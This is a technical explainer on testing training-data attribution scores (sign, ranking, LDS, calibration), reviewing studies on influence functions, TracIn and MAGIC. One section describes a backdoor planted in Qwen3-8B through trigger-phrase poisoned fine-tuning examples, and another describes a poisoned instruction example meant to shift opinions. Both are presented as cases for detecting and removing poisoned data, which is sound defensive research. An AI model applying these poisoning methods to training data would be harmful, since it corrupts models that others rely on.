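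Koh and colleagues studied a realistic version of this problem, using a dataset of sentence pairs written by crowdworkers. The rank correlation between the workers' estimated and actual effects on test loss ranged from 0.77 to 0.86, depending on genre. That may be enough to decide whose work to examine first, but it doesn't determine how much each worker should be paid.

Duplicates make payment harder still, even if every removal effect is exact. In the earlier example, the two copies together contribute 10, but their separate removal effects add up to only 3.3. If two people had each supplied one copy, paying them according to those effects would leave two thirds of their joint contribution unpaid.

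## When is the expected sign itself wrong?

An expected sign belongs to a specification, so a correct attribution method can fail a sign test written for a different one. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* defines a specification as a choice of behaviour to measure, change to make to the data, and training process to follow. If $B(q;\theta)$ is the behaviour on query $q$ of a model with parameters $\theta$, the influence of training example $k$ is

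$$I(q,k)=\mathbb{E}\big[B(q;\theta_k)-B(q;\theta)\big],$$

where $\theta$ is the trained model, $\theta_k$ is the model that results from changing example $k$, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the randomness in training. Changing the specification can reverse the sign, as when removing a point moves a prediction toward the true value but so far past it that the squared loss rises.

### Correct influences with opposite signs

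The paper compared specifications on FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images. It used logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters, which has a single best solution that a computer can find almost exactly. For each of 1,000 queries, it scored 1,000 training images under two specifications that differed in one choice. The rank correlation below is Kendall's tau.

| What differs | Comparison | Rank correlation | Sign agreement |
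|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Loss and soft margin | 1.00 | 100% |
| Behaviour | Loss and hard margin | 0.75 | 82% |
| Behaviour | Loss and logit | 0.41 | 57% |
| Data change | Very small upweighting and removal | 0.98 | 78% |
| Data change | Upweighting 10,000 times larger and removal | 0.77 | 75% |
| Training process | One training step and five steps | 0.96 | 99% |
| Training process | One training step and inverse Hessian | 0.04 | 52% |

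The paper aligned the scores so that a positive sign always means an increase in the behaviour. The soft margin rises whenever the loss falls, yet the two agreed perfectly, so the paper must have counted a fall in loss as an increase. The paper also proves that replacing a behaviour with any strictly increasing function of it leaves the exact ranking unchanged. The same argument applies to signs, so one set of expected signs can be used for the probability, log-probability and log-odds of the correct answer.

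A logit is the raw score that a model gives a class before it converts the scores into probabilities. The correct class's logit can rise even when the loss gets worse, because the loss also depends on the other classes' logits. Suppose a model gives the correct class a logit of 2 and two other classes 1 and 0, so the loss is 0.41. If a change in training raises the first two logits to 2.1 and 1.5, the loss rises to 0.51. The hard margin, which is the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit, falls from 1 to 0.6. A test that takes its expected signs from the loss would therefore penalize a method that calculated the change in the correct class's logit exactly.

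The choice of training process made even more difference. A single training step on an example moves the parameters along that example's gradient, while the inverse Hessian estimates where they would settle if training continued to a new optimum. The two scores had the same sign for only 52% of the images, and their rankings were almost unrelated overall. The rankings still shared 38% of their top 50 images, compared with about 5% expected for unrelated rankings. The plain gradient product approximates the effect of a single step, so testing it against the signs expected from retraining could make it look no better than chance even if it estimated that step perfectly. However, the paper doesn't give the proportion of positive scores, so the exact agreement expected by chance is unknown.

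### A displaced zero

Very small upweighting and removal put about 99% of pairs of images in the same order but gave different signs to 22% of the images. A reversed sign convention can't be the reason, because it would have reversed the order too. If two scores rank the images identically, their signs can differ only for images that fall between the two zero points. So the zero point had probably moved past about a fifth of the images, many of which may have had very small effects.

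The paper doesn't explain the gap. One possible cause is the balance between the data and the penalty. To illustrate, a toy model fits a single number $\theta$ to the values 1, 2.5 and 5.5 by minimizing the average of $\tfrac12(\theta-y)^2$ plus a penalty of $\tfrac14\theta^2$. The mean of the values is 3, but the penalty lowers $\theta$ to 2. The query is the value 5.

Giving the 2.5 slightly more weight pulls $\theta$ up from 2, toward the query, so the 2.5 is helpful by this test. Removing it and averaging over the other two values raises the mean to 3.25 and $\theta$ to 2.17, which is also closer to the query, so by that test the 2.5 is harmful.

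| Value | Fall in loss per unit of extra weight | Rise in loss after removal |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | +7.00 | +2.85 |
| 2.5 | +1.00 | −0.49 |
| 1 | −2.00 | −1.78 |

Both columns are correct and rank the values in the same order, but their signs differ for one of the three values. Upweighting a value increases the total weight of the data relative to the penalty, whereas removing a value and taking a new average leaves that relative weight unchanged. The signs differ for any value between $\theta$ and the mean. If we still divided the remaining losses by three after the removal, $\theta$ would fall to 1.86 and the signs would agree, so whether an expected sign is right can depend on the divisor.

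A comparison on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, gave a stranger result. The paper used a small neural network and approximated removal by optimizing again from the trained network instead of from scratch. Upweighting and removal agreed in sign for only 5% of the images, and the rank correlation was −0.05. If the scores had been similar except for reversed signs, the correlation would have been near −1. The most natural reading is that, for a typical query, nearly all the images had one sign under upweighting and the opposite sign under removal.

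The paper doesn't explain this result either. Perhaps the network had not finished training, so further optimization changed the query's loss in much the same way whichever image the researchers had altered. Reversing the sign of one measure to align it with the other would then give this shared change opposite signs in the two measures. Small differences in where the optimization stopped could then have scrambled the order. If so, the remedy is to optimize again without changing the data and subtract the resulting change in loss from both measures.

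### Choosing the behaviour for a backdoor

The same paper shows the practical harm of measuring the wrong behaviour. It fine-tuned the language model Qwen3-8B on 5,000 science questions, each with an explanation and an answer. In 500 of them, a trigger phrase appeared in a particular context with a wrong answer. Another 500 contained the trigger in a different context and kept the right answer. After training, the model gave the planted wrong answer to 81% of new questions that had both the trigger and the first context.

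The paper then removed the 500 examples with the highest scores and retrained. With TracIn, the results depended heavily on the behaviour.

| Behaviour scored with TracIn | Share of poisoned examples removed | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of the planted answer | 84% | 5.3% |
| Its margin over the strongest rival | 75% | 5.1% |
| Loss on the whole response | 50% | 56% |
| Loss on the explanation only | 11% | 80% |
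| *All the poisoned examples and nothing else* | *100%* | *5.0%* |

As expected, the loss on the explanation barely detected the poisoned examples, since their explanations were correct. But using the logit was not enough by itself. Scoring it with a plain gradient product at the end of training found only 22% of the poisoned examples, and the attack still succeeded 80% of the time. In a separate test on finding mislabelled photographs, TracIn also did better with the logit than with the loss, but an influence function did worse with the logit.

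The expected sign also depends on which answer the query specifies. A poisoned example should make the model more likely to give the wrong answer and less likely to give the right one. With the wrong answer as the target, TracIn's ranking had an average precision of 0.87, where 1 would mean that every poisoned example ranked above all the others. With the right answer as the target, the average precision fell to 0.06. Random rankings scored about 0.11, and ranking every poisoned example last would give about 0.05. The poisoned examples had therefore moved from near the top of the ranking to near the bottom, which is the correct result.

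Removing 75% of the poisoned examples disabled the backdoor as completely as removing all of them, while removing 22% did almost nothing. The poisoned examples clearly caused the attack as a group, but removing any single one would probably have had no measurable effect.

### Signs that change during training

An expected sign may be right at one point in training and wrong at another. For example, in the toy network of Lee and colleagues, training on the dog improves performance on the sparrow early in training but harms it later.

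The network learns broad distinctions first because they account for more of the variation in the data. If $s$ measures how much a distinction accounts for, its strength in the network at time $t$ is

$$g(t)=\frac{s\,e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau}-1+s/g_0},$$

where $g_0$ is its small initial strength and $\tau$ sets the speed of learning. The strength stays near zero for a while and then rises quickly to $s$, and the rise comes earlier when $s$ is larger. The network therefore learns to separate animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and finally dogs from cats.

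In a simplified account, the effect of training on the dog changes sign as the network learns. At first, training on the dog teaches the network features that all animals share, such as the ability to move, which also lowers its loss on the sparrow. Once the network has learned what animals have in common, but not how mammals differ from birds, it makes nearly the same predictions for both. Its prediction for "has feathers" might be 0.5, halfway between the dog's 0 and the sparrow's 1. More training on the dog pulls this shared prediction toward 0, which raises the sparrow's loss. This harm fades when the network can tell the two apart. By the end of training it fits both animals perfectly, so a slight change in the dog's weight in the training loss has no effect on the sparrow's loss.

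Lee and colleagues derived the change of sign and confirmed it by retraining. They also found it with a Bayesian influence function, which adds random noise to the parameters around a checkpoint and records the losses on both animals. More weight on the dog should help the sparrow if the two losses tend to rise and fall together, and harm it if they tend to move in opposite directions. The Bayesian results are not independent confirmation, because they were displayed for the settings that best matched retraining, so the derivation and the retraining are much stronger evidence.

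They also removed the dog for only 100 passes through the data, starting at different times, and measured the effect on the cat. Removing it around pass 3,000 had the most harmful effect on the cat, while removing it around pass 6,000 had the most helpful. The expected sign for this pair therefore depends on when the dog is removed.

Their more general explanation treats a transition in training as a competition between two solutions, $U$ and $V$. Let $\pi_U$ and $\pi_V$ be the probabilities of the two solutions, and $\mu_{i,U}$ the average loss on example $i$ under solution $U$. The competition adds the following term to the covariance between the losses on examples $i$ and $j$:

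$$\pi_U\pi_V\,(\mu_{i,U}-\mu_{i,V})(\mu_{j,U}-\mu_{j,V}).$$

If the new solution is better for one example and worse for the other, the term is negative, which means the examples harm each other. The term is largest in magnitude when the two solutions are equally probable. Two examples that normally help each other could therefore harm each other during the transition and then help each other again.

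Lee and colleagues also looked for sign changes in Pythia, a family of small language models. Very early in training, learning opening brackets and similar marks helped the model learn the closing ones, and vice versa. This effect soon reversed as the model learned to tell them apart. This finding comes from Bayesian influence estimates, so it is weaker evidence than the retraining in the toy model.

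Methods such as TracIn, which sum influence over all of training, have a related problem. If an example contributes +5 in an early stage and −4 in a later one, its total is +1. That may be the right sign for its overall effect, but it hides two much larger effects. A test of the total should not use an expected sign that applies to only one stage.

### Signs that differ between training runs

Even when the specification and the checkpoint are fixed, a training example may help in one training run and hurt in another. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) measured how often training noise obscures the removal effect in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*. They trained small image classifiers with and without each training example, using ten random seeds and the last five checkpoints of each run. For every pair of training and test images, they tested whether the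 average removal effect differed from zero. The table gives the average p-values.

| What varied between runs | Handwritten digits (three classes) | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting parameters | 0.331 | 0.692 |
| Order of the data | 0.025 | 0.487 |

Starting parameters caused more variation than the order of the data. The training sets contained only 150 and 500 images, so each image should have mattered far more than it would in a normal dataset. If no image had any effect, a well-calibrated test would give an average p-value of 0.5, so the average of 0.692 suggests that the test was not well calibrated. The p-values are therefore more useful for comparing sources of noise than for judging individual effects.

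A method can also be more stable than the effect it estimates. Across models trained on the digits from different starting parameters, the cosine similarity between gradients had an average p-value of 0.003, compared with 0.331 for the removal effect. Nguyen, Seo and Oh call this overconfident. In a sign test, such a method would give nearly the same signs in every run, even for pairs whose measured signs changed from run to run.

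Their comparison of methods also contains a real case of conflicting sign conventions. Influence function scores correlated negatively with gradient product scores, which they attribute to a minus sign in only one of the formulas. As written, their influence function formula gives the effect of upweighting an example, so perfect scores should have correlated negatively with the effect of removing it. None of the methods' average scores correlated with the average removal effect in either direction, so correcting the sign would not have produced a correlation.

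The number of runs needed to establish a sign depends on the size of the effect relative to the noise. Suppose we train pairs of models, one with the example and one without, and the differences within pairs are normally distributed.

| Average effect ÷ standard deviation of one difference | Chance that one pair of runs gives the right sign | Pairs needed for the average to be right 95% of the time |
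|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 3 |
| 0.5 | 69% | 11 |
| 0.1 | 54% | 271 |
| 0.01 | 50.4% | About 27,000 |

For the smallest effects, the sign in a single run is almost random, so the expected sign has to refer to an average over runs. Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that this noise is why attribution methods often seem unable to predict the effect of removing one example. They found that the correlation between predicted and actual outputs was close to zero in individual runs but clear when they averaged over many seeds. They conclude that the removal effect is noisy but not impossible to predict.

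Fixing the random seed doesn't solve the problem. Removing one example can shift all the later ones to different positions in the sequence of training batches, and small differences early in training can grow until they produce a very different model. The sign for one seed is then exactly defined but may be a poor guide to any other run. In a test on CIFAR-10, Mlodozeniec and colleagues removed the 5,000 images that an influence function predicted to be most harmful. Accuracy improved more, on average, when they chose the images by predicted effect across ten seeds than when they chose them separately for each seed.

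Another option is to restrict a sign test to pairs whose measured effects are stable. Nguyen, Seo and Oh recommend this after finding such pairs in most of their experiments, although the pairs were rare. The restriction makes the expected signs more trustworthy, but a good result would apply only to similarly stable pairs, and most examples that someone might want to attribute could be outside that group.

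The sign of the average effect can also differ from the sign in most runs. Suppose removing an example raises the loss by 0.01 in four runs out of five and lowers it by 0.1 in the fifth. The average effect is negative, even though the loss rises in most runs. Panda and colleagues therefore compare whole distributions. Their score, $\mu$, measures how easily one could tell runs with the example from runs without it, and its sign gives the direction of the difference. If the outcomes follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, $\mu$ is the difference between their averages. With $\mu=0.5$, a random run without the example would have a higher outcome than a random run with it about 64% of the time.

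They avoid hundreds of retrainings by estimating $\mu$ from the gradients at many points in a single run, but this assumes that variation within a run can stand in for variation between runs. Their scores varied less across three seeds than those of LESS, a method that averages gradient similarities. For instruction data used to train Llama-3.1-8B, the standard deviation relative to the average score was 64% lower.

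One poisoned example in that data was a story about Joe Biden's childhood with subtly negative remarks. LESS gave it a score of 0.04, because its gradients were on average about as similar to the query's as those of other data. Panda and colleagues' method gave it 2.64, because the two distributions of similarities differed greatly in their tails. An expected sign for the average would have been almost meaningless for this example, even though it was planted to change the model's opinions.

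## What does retraining show about direction, order and size?

The most direct way to test a score's direction is to delete or upweight the examples it picks out, retrain, and see which way the behaviour moves. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* with four open-weight language models of one to seven billion parameters. They studied abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer, such as when AI will take over the world.

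They collected 300 such questions and gave each a one-sentence refusal as its target answer. Then they used influence functions with EK-FAC to estimate how each of 64,000 fine-tuning examples affected the log-probability of those refusals. A positive score means the example should make the model abstain more. For each model, they selected the 1,600 examples (2.5% of the data) with the highest scores, which should be helpful, and the 1,600 with the lowest, which should be harmful. They deleted one set or doubled its weight, and retrained from the same base model with the data in the same order.

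If the scores have the right direction, the model should abstain more after the researchers double the helpful examples or delete the harmful ones, and less after the opposite changes. Neither happened reliably. The effects were unstable during training, no clearer than those of changing random examples, and sometimes in the wrong direction.

If the direction is correct, a larger change to the data should also move the behaviour further. Luo and colleagues tried several weights, and sets of 800, 1,600 and 3,200 examples, and found no consistent dose–response pattern. In several cases a larger set moved abstention in the wrong direction.

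They repeated the experiment on the largest model with a different behaviour, refusing harmful requests. They tested it on five benchmarks of harmful requests and jailbreaks, so the signs can be counted.

| Change to the data | Predicted change in refusals | Benchmarks that moved as predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Double the helpful examples | Up | 0 of 5 |
| Delete the harmful examples | Up | 1 of 5 |
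| Double the harmful examples | Down | 3 of 5 (one did not move) |
| Delete the helpful examples | Down | 4 of 5 |

Excluding the one benchmark result that did not change, 8 of 19 signs match (42%), compared with 48% expected by chance given the proportions of increases and decreases. The last two rows look better only because 16 of the 19 changes were decreases; deleting random examples also lowered all five results. But the five benchmarks share the same four retrained models, so the 19 signs carry little more information than four would, which is too little to show that the scores contain no information about direction.

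The choice of which behaviour to measure may also explain some of the failure. The scores predict the log-probability of particular refusals, while Luo and colleagues measured how often another language model judged an answer to be an abstention. Deleting an example could change the log-probability as predicted without changing many answers.

### Why rewriting is a different test

Luo and colleagues then kept the instructions of the selected examples but replaced the responses with stock refusals, which had a much larger effect. The table gives the share of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained.

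| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | Helpful examples rewritten | Harmful examples rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35% | 39% | 43% | 49% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 48% | 48% | 56% | 63% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42% | 47% | 63% | 49% |
| OLMo2-7B | 47% | 50% | 60% | 63% |

Replacing the responses with statements of compliance had the opposite effect and made the models abstain less.

This result doesn't test whether the scores predict direction correctly. An influence score predicts what happens when the original response gets more or less weight. A new response has a different gradient, so its influence may have the opposite sign. When Luo and colleagues recalculated the scores with refusals in place of the original responses, the harmful examples became helpful. The new text determined the direction of the change in abstention, which is why rewriting examples at either end of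 the ranking moved abstention in the same direction.

The comparison with random examples tests the selection instead, and it shows that influence scores found instructions where a new response had an unusually large effect on abstention. Many of these instructions were themselves questions without a good answer, so a refusal was a well-targeted training example. On OLMo2-1B, choosing examples by the absolute size of their influence scores, which discards the sign, was also among the most effective methods.

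The sign also depended on the model. Of the 1,600 examples that scored as most harmful for Gemma3-4B, between 12.5% and 15.2% were among the 1,600 that scored as most helpful for each of the other models. Two unrelated selections of that size would share about 2.5%.

### How the linear datamodeling score works

Acting on the highest and lowest scores tests only the ends of a ranking. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests whether the scores can put the effects of many random changes to the data in the right order. For one query, it takes five steps:

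1. Choose many random subsets of the training data to remove, all of the same size.
2. Retrain the model without each subset. If training is random, use several seeds and average the results.
3. Measure how much the query's loss changes each time.
4. Predict each change by adding up the scores of the removed examples.
5. Calculate Spearman's rank correlation between the predicted and measured changes.

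Researchers then average over queries. If $R_j$ is the $j$th removed subset and $s(z,q)$ is the score of example $z$ for query $q$, the prediction in step 4 is

$$\hat\Delta_j=\sum_{z\in R_j}s(z,q).$$

An LDS of 1 means the predicted order is perfect, and unrelated scores would get 0 on average. Some researchers work with the examples they keep instead of those they remove, which is equivalent once the signs match.

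The toy model from the opening section fits a mean to the training points 1, 2 and 6, and its query is 5. The training points have three subsets of size two.

| Values removed | Predicted change in loss | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | −2.00 | −1.50 |
| 1 and 6 | +0.67 | +2.50 |
| 2 and 6 | +1.33 | +6.00 |

The LDS is 1, although the two predicted increases are only about a quarter of their real size.

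The same retrained models can be used for every query and every attribution method, so the LDS takes much less computation than removing examples one at a time. But it tests sums of scores, so two errors in the same subset can cancel, and an interaction between two examples can make a prediction wrong even if both scores are right. Larger subsets allow more interactions, so LDS values from studies that removed different shares of the data aren't directly comparable.

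### Removing an example from one training step

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, tested how well attribution scores rank the effects of individual examples. They left one example out of one training step, ran all the later steps as before, and measured the change in the final loss on a query. They then calculated the rank correlation between these changes and the scores. This removal is narrower than deleting an example from the dataset, because a model that makes several passes through the data still trains on the example in the other passes. But its effect on a given run can be measured exactly, apart from small numerical differences.

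They tested methods that follow the effect of the removal through the rest of training. With plain gradient descent, omitting $z$ at step $t$ shifts the parameters by the learning rate $\eta_t$ times the gradient of $z$. Each later step then changes that shift according to the curvature $H$ at the time. The predicted change in the query's loss at the end of training, step $T$, is

$$\eta_t\,\nabla L(q,\theta_T)^\top (I-\eta_{T-1}H_{T-1})\cdots(I-\eta_{t+1}H_{t+1})\,\nabla L(z,\theta_t).$$

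Most modern models are trained with AdamW rather than plain gradient descent. AdamW keeps running averages of the gradient and its square to set each parameter's step size. Omitting an example therefore changes both averages as well as the parameters, and the changed averages affect later steps. Deng and colleagues derived a formula that tracks all three changes and takes about three times the computation. The table compares the rank correlations of the two formulas for models trained with AdamW.

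| Model | Learning rate | Plain gradient descent formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.00005 | 0.432 | 0.825 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.000002 | 0.197 | 0.342 |
| Small image network | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| Same image network | 0.00001 | 0.526 | 0.791 |

A control experiment makes the explanation convincing by showing that each formula works for the optimizer it describes. When Deng and colleagues trained the image network with plain gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.001, the older formula reached 0.808 and the AdamW formula only 0.036.

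For the image network at the high learning rate, the correlation stayed at 0.09 even when the formula matched the optimizer. Each step of the calculation replaces a curved path with a straight line. A higher learning rate makes the error at each step larger, and a longer run accumulates more of these errors. At a learning rate of 0.0001, doubling GPT-2's training text from about 131,000 to 262,000 tokens lowered the AdamW formula's correlation from 0.672 to 0.327. For removals close to the end of training, the predicted order within a batch was almost perfect even at high learning rates.

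The best correlations therefore call for some caution. The image network trained for only 78 steps, and AdamW typically moves a parameter by no more than about the learning rate at each step. At a learning rate of 0.00001, most parameters would have moved by less than 0.001 in the whole run. A linear approximation works well for a network whose parameters have barely changed, but few people need to attribute the behaviour of a network trained so little.

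### Short windows and full runs

In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) measured the LDS over much longer training. They trained GPT-2-style models with 86 million and 152 million parameters from scratch, half on web text and half on synthetic arithmetic. The arithmetic included problems with multiplication followed by addition. The 200 test problems used the opposite order, which was excluded from the training data.

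The attribution method MAGIC works backward through every training step to calculate how the query's loss would respond to a tiny change in the weight of each 512-token block of text. The scores are exact only for tiny changes, and removing a block is a large one, so they still need to be checked by retraining.

MAGIC's calculation failed over the full run of the smaller model because the quantity it carries backward grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step. Over 30,518 steps, that compounds to a factor of more than $10^{50}$, and 44.7% of the scores were not finite. Limiting the growth made all the scores finite, but the LDS was only 0.217 with one seed and 0.168 with another. Each LDS is a rank correlation over just 12 subsets, so it would have to reach about 0.59 to be significant at the 5% level. These results give no evidence that the full-run scores predict the effects of retraining, but they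 don't rule out a moderate correlation.

Short windows worked much better. From each of four checkpoints of the larger model, they trained for another 100 steps and attributed only those steps. They then repeated each window 48 times, removing a random 1% of the blocks each time.

| Starting point | Test problems solved at the start | Median LDS |
|---|---|---|
| Before the skill | 0 of 200 | 0.991 |
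| Skill appearing | 17 of 200 | 0.863 |
| Skill forming | 89 of 200 | 0.992 |
| Skill present | 174 of 200 | 0.991 |

For the smaller model, with batches of 256 blocks, the LDS was between 0.57 and 0.94 for windows of 100 steps, 0.28 for 200 steps and −0.08 for 400. Batch size also affected the LDS, and the experiments didn't fully separate its effect from that of window length.

As a control, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues scored the same blocks with a plain gradient product at the start of the window. Its LDS was between −0.08 and 0.10 in four windows of the smaller model, and 0.13 and 0.21 in two windows of the larger one. It put arithmetic among the most helpful blocks and web text among the most harmful, as most people would expect for an arithmetic test. These scores would have done well on a sign test based on that intuition, even though they hardly predicted the results of retraining.

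The opposite mistake is to expect every block in a group to have a helpful sign because the group as a whole is essential. One kind of arithmetic text consisted of worked examples, which show every intermediate result. The researchers deleted all of them from the training data at the point where the skill was appearing, and then trained the model for eight passes. It solved none of the test problems, compared with an average of 148 after they deleted the same number of random blocks. The worked examples were therefore essential as a group.

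But in the 100-step window from the same checkpoint, worked examples appeared at 2.6 times their expected rate among the most helpful 5% of blocks and 2.4 times among the most harmful 5%. The average score for each kind of text was small and changed sign between windows. When thousands of other worked examples remain, the effect of deleting one block presumably depends on details such as the numbers in it. A sign test that gave every worked example the group's sign would count against MAGIC in a window where it predicted the effects of removal well. Worked examples also had the same format as the test, so deleting them may have removed the format as well as the arithmetic.

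These scores are specific to a single run. In windows with identical blocks but a different batch size, optimizer or numerical setting, the rank correlation between block scores was between −0.01 and 0.09. But worked examples were concentrated at both ends of the ranking across runs.

### Earlier explanations of the mismatch

The difficulty with long runs has been known for several years. Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, studied how far two training runs drift apart when one gives an example slightly different weight. If $\varepsilon$ is the change in weight and $S$ is the sum of the learning rates over all steps, the distance between the final parameters is at most

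$$C\varepsilon S\,(1+e^{2AS}),$$

where $C$ and $A$ are constants that depend on the model and data. An influence function assumes that the distance stays proportional to $\varepsilon$, with a factor that doesn't keep growing. The exponential term allows it to grow very quickly.

This is only an upper limit, but the distance did grow exponentially when they trained BERT on film reviews and an image classifier on CIFAR-10. They then reduced the weight of one example at a time and continued training from a checkpoint, keeping the order of the data and all other random choices fixed. Even with this randomness removed, the correlation between influence scores and the actual changes in loss fell as training continued. For BERT, it was high after a few steps but soon dropped to around zero. For the image classifier, it started lower and declined steadily.

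Schioppa and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't judge influence functions by retraining from scratch, because the functions can predict only a limited number of further training steps. This conclusion is fair to the method, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what a model would have been like without certain data.

Bae, Ng and colleagues, in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022), had reached a related conclusion by a different route. They compared influence estimates with the effects of real removals. The correlation was 0.999 for a logistic regression and 0.032 for a small neural network. They divided the mismatch into five parts:

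- **Starting point.** Retraining starts from the original random parameters, while an influence function describes a small move away from the trained ones.
- **Damping.** Practical methods add a constant to the curvature so that they can invert it. This has the same effect as penalizing any move away from the trained parameters.
- **Unfinished training.** If the model hasn't reached a minimum, further training without the example also improves its fit to everything else.
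- **Linear approximation.** The real response to removal is curved.
- **Approximate inversion.** Nobody can invert the full curvature matrix of a large network exactly.

The starting point, damping and unfinished training accounted for most of the mismatch in every task. Bae and colleagues regard these as differences in what is being measured rather than errors in the estimate. They defined a new target that matches what the influence function calculates, which is the effect of raising the loss on one example while keeping the model's parameters and its other predictions close to what they were. For the same small network, the correlation with this target was 0.974. In five image networks, with 20 removals each, the correlation ranged from −0.55 to 0.45 for retraining from scratch and from 0.81 to 0.99 for the new target.

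The new target may be good enough for finding mislabelled examples, but signs expected from retraining could be wrong for it.

### Testing size

Signs and correlations leave out different features of the scores. Suppose four examples have true removal effects of 6, 2, −1 and −3, and three methods score them as shown in the table.

| | True effect | One tenth of the effect | Effect plus 5 | Averages of pairs |
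|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example A | 6 | 0.6 | 11 | 4 |
| Example B | 2 | 0.2 | 7 | 4 |
| Example C | −1 | −0.1 | 4 | −2 |
| Example D | −3 | −0.3 | 2 | −2 |
| *Sign agreement* | | *100%* | *50%* | *100%* |
| *Correlation* | | *1.00* | *1.00* | *0.88* |
| *Calibration slope* | | *10* | *1* | *1* |
| *Calibration intercept* | | *0* | *−5* | *0* |
| *Mean absolute error* | | *2.7* | *5* | *1.5* |

Scores at one tenth of the true effects have perfect sign agreement and perfect correlation, so neither measure shows whether a score should be 0.6 or 6. Adding 5 to the true effects also keeps the correlation perfect, but it makes the harmful examples C and D look helpful, an error that a sign test would reveal. Correlation can reveal errors in the order of examples with the same sign, which don't affect sign agreement.

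The LDS has the same limitations. If every subset has the same number of examples, adding 5 to every score adds the same amount to every prediction, so the order of the predictions doesn't change. The LDS can therefore be 1 even if every example has a positive score, including the harmful ones. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues checked the sign of their scores in their four main windows by correlating the summed scores for each removal with the fall in loss. The correlation was positive for all 32 combinations of query and window. This confirms their sign convention, in which positive scores mark harmful blocks, but it doesn't show that zero separates harmful blocks from helpful ones.

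Calibration tests the size directly. Plot the measured effects $\Delta_i$ against the scores $s_i$ and fit a straight line:

$$\Delta_i = a + b\,s_i + \text{error}_i.$$

The slope $b$ is the average rise in the measured effect when the score rises by one. A slope of 10 means that differences between scores are ten times too small. The slope equals the correlation multiplied by the standard deviation of the measured effects and divided by that of the scores, so the correlation alone doesn't determine it. The intercept $a$ is the average effect the line predicts for an example with a score of zero, and it should be zero.

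A calibration error in the intercept can reverse signs. If the slope is positive, the line crosses zero at a score of $-a/b$, so examples with scores between zero and that value tend to have the wrong sign. For the scores with 5 added, the line crosses zero at 5, so the scores of 4 and 2 have the wrong sign. The error therefore affects sign agreement only if some examples have scores in that range. If all four true effects had been above 5 or below −5, adding 5 would have reversed none of the signs.

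A slope of 1 and an intercept of 0 don't guarantee accurate scores. The last column replaces each effect with the average of a pair. Its calibration is perfect, but it gives A and B the same score even though A has three times the effect. The mean absolute error, which is the average distance between the score and the true effect, measures this inaccuracy. A useful baseline is the error from scoring every example zero, which is 3 here. Scores at one tenth of the true effects barely improve on that baseline, and the scores with 5 added do worse.

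Training noise affects these measures differently. Suppose a method predicts every average effect perfectly, but the measurement noise has the same variance as the effects. The correlation falls to about 0.71, while the slope still averages 1. The absolute error rises because it includes the noise, so researchers need to repeat some measurements to estimate how much error a perfect method would still have. Noise in the scores, unlike measurement noise, tends to pull the slope toward zero.

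The two variables also have to be in the same units. Leaving the $1/n$ out of an influence function makes the slope $1/n$ even if nothing else is wrong. The cosine scores of Sindlinger and colleagues aren't in units of loss. Researchers can estimate a conversion factor from some of the retraining results and test it on the rest, but a single factor can't correct errors that differ between examples, such as those caused by leverage in linear regression.

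A conversion factor may also not apply to other data or another stage of training. Koh and colleagues note that the underestimation they found for groups need not occur in general. In the four windows of Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, the typical effect of removing 1% of the blocks shrank by a factor of 44 from the first window to the last. The test loss shrank by a factor of about 600, so the effect grew from 0.08% to 1.1% of the remaining loss. Whether the data mattered more or less by the end therefore depends on whether the effect is measured in absolute terms or relative to the loss.

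Deng and colleagues measured absolute error for a small network trained on handwritten digits. They separated the error due to using the wrong optimizer from the rest. Most of the remaining error came from misjudging how far the parameters would move, and very little came from treating the query's loss as linear. This suggests that better estimates of the parameter change would improve the accuracy of the scores' size more than a more exact treatment of the loss would, at least for removals from a single step in a network this small.

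### What each check costs

The computing time a check takes depends mainly on how many times researchers have to retrain. Even with small models, it can run to hundreds of hours. Sindlinger and colleagues estimate that reproducing their filtering experiments would take about 730 hours on one graphics processor, and they used 1,730 hours in all, including failed runs. Deng and colleagues report about 400 hours for all their experiments. Their rank correlations needed 50 to 200 single removals in each setting, and another analysis, of two small image networks, removed each of 4,992 training examples in turn.

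Once the retraining results exist, calibration needs only a different calculation on the same numbers. Results from removing random subsets can calibrate the sums of scores, but only results from removing one example at a time can calibrate the scores of individual examples.

| Check | What a good result can establish | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Expected sign | The scores contain information about direction for pairs like those tested | No retraining if the signs come from algebra or labels; at least one extra model if they come from filtering out data with a known property |
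| Retrieval | Data with a known property appears near the top of the ranking more often than under a simple search | One model without the property, plus scores for a large sample of the training data |
| LDS | Sums of scores put the effects of removing random subsets in the right order | Dozens of retrainings, which can serve every query; 48 per window for Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues |
| Single removal | The direction and order of individual effects, and their size if the scores have the right units | One retraining per example, multiplied by the number of seeds |
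| Calibration | Predicted sizes are right on average, and a score of zero means no effect | No extra retraining after an LDS or single-removal check, but the effects must be large enough to measure through the noise |
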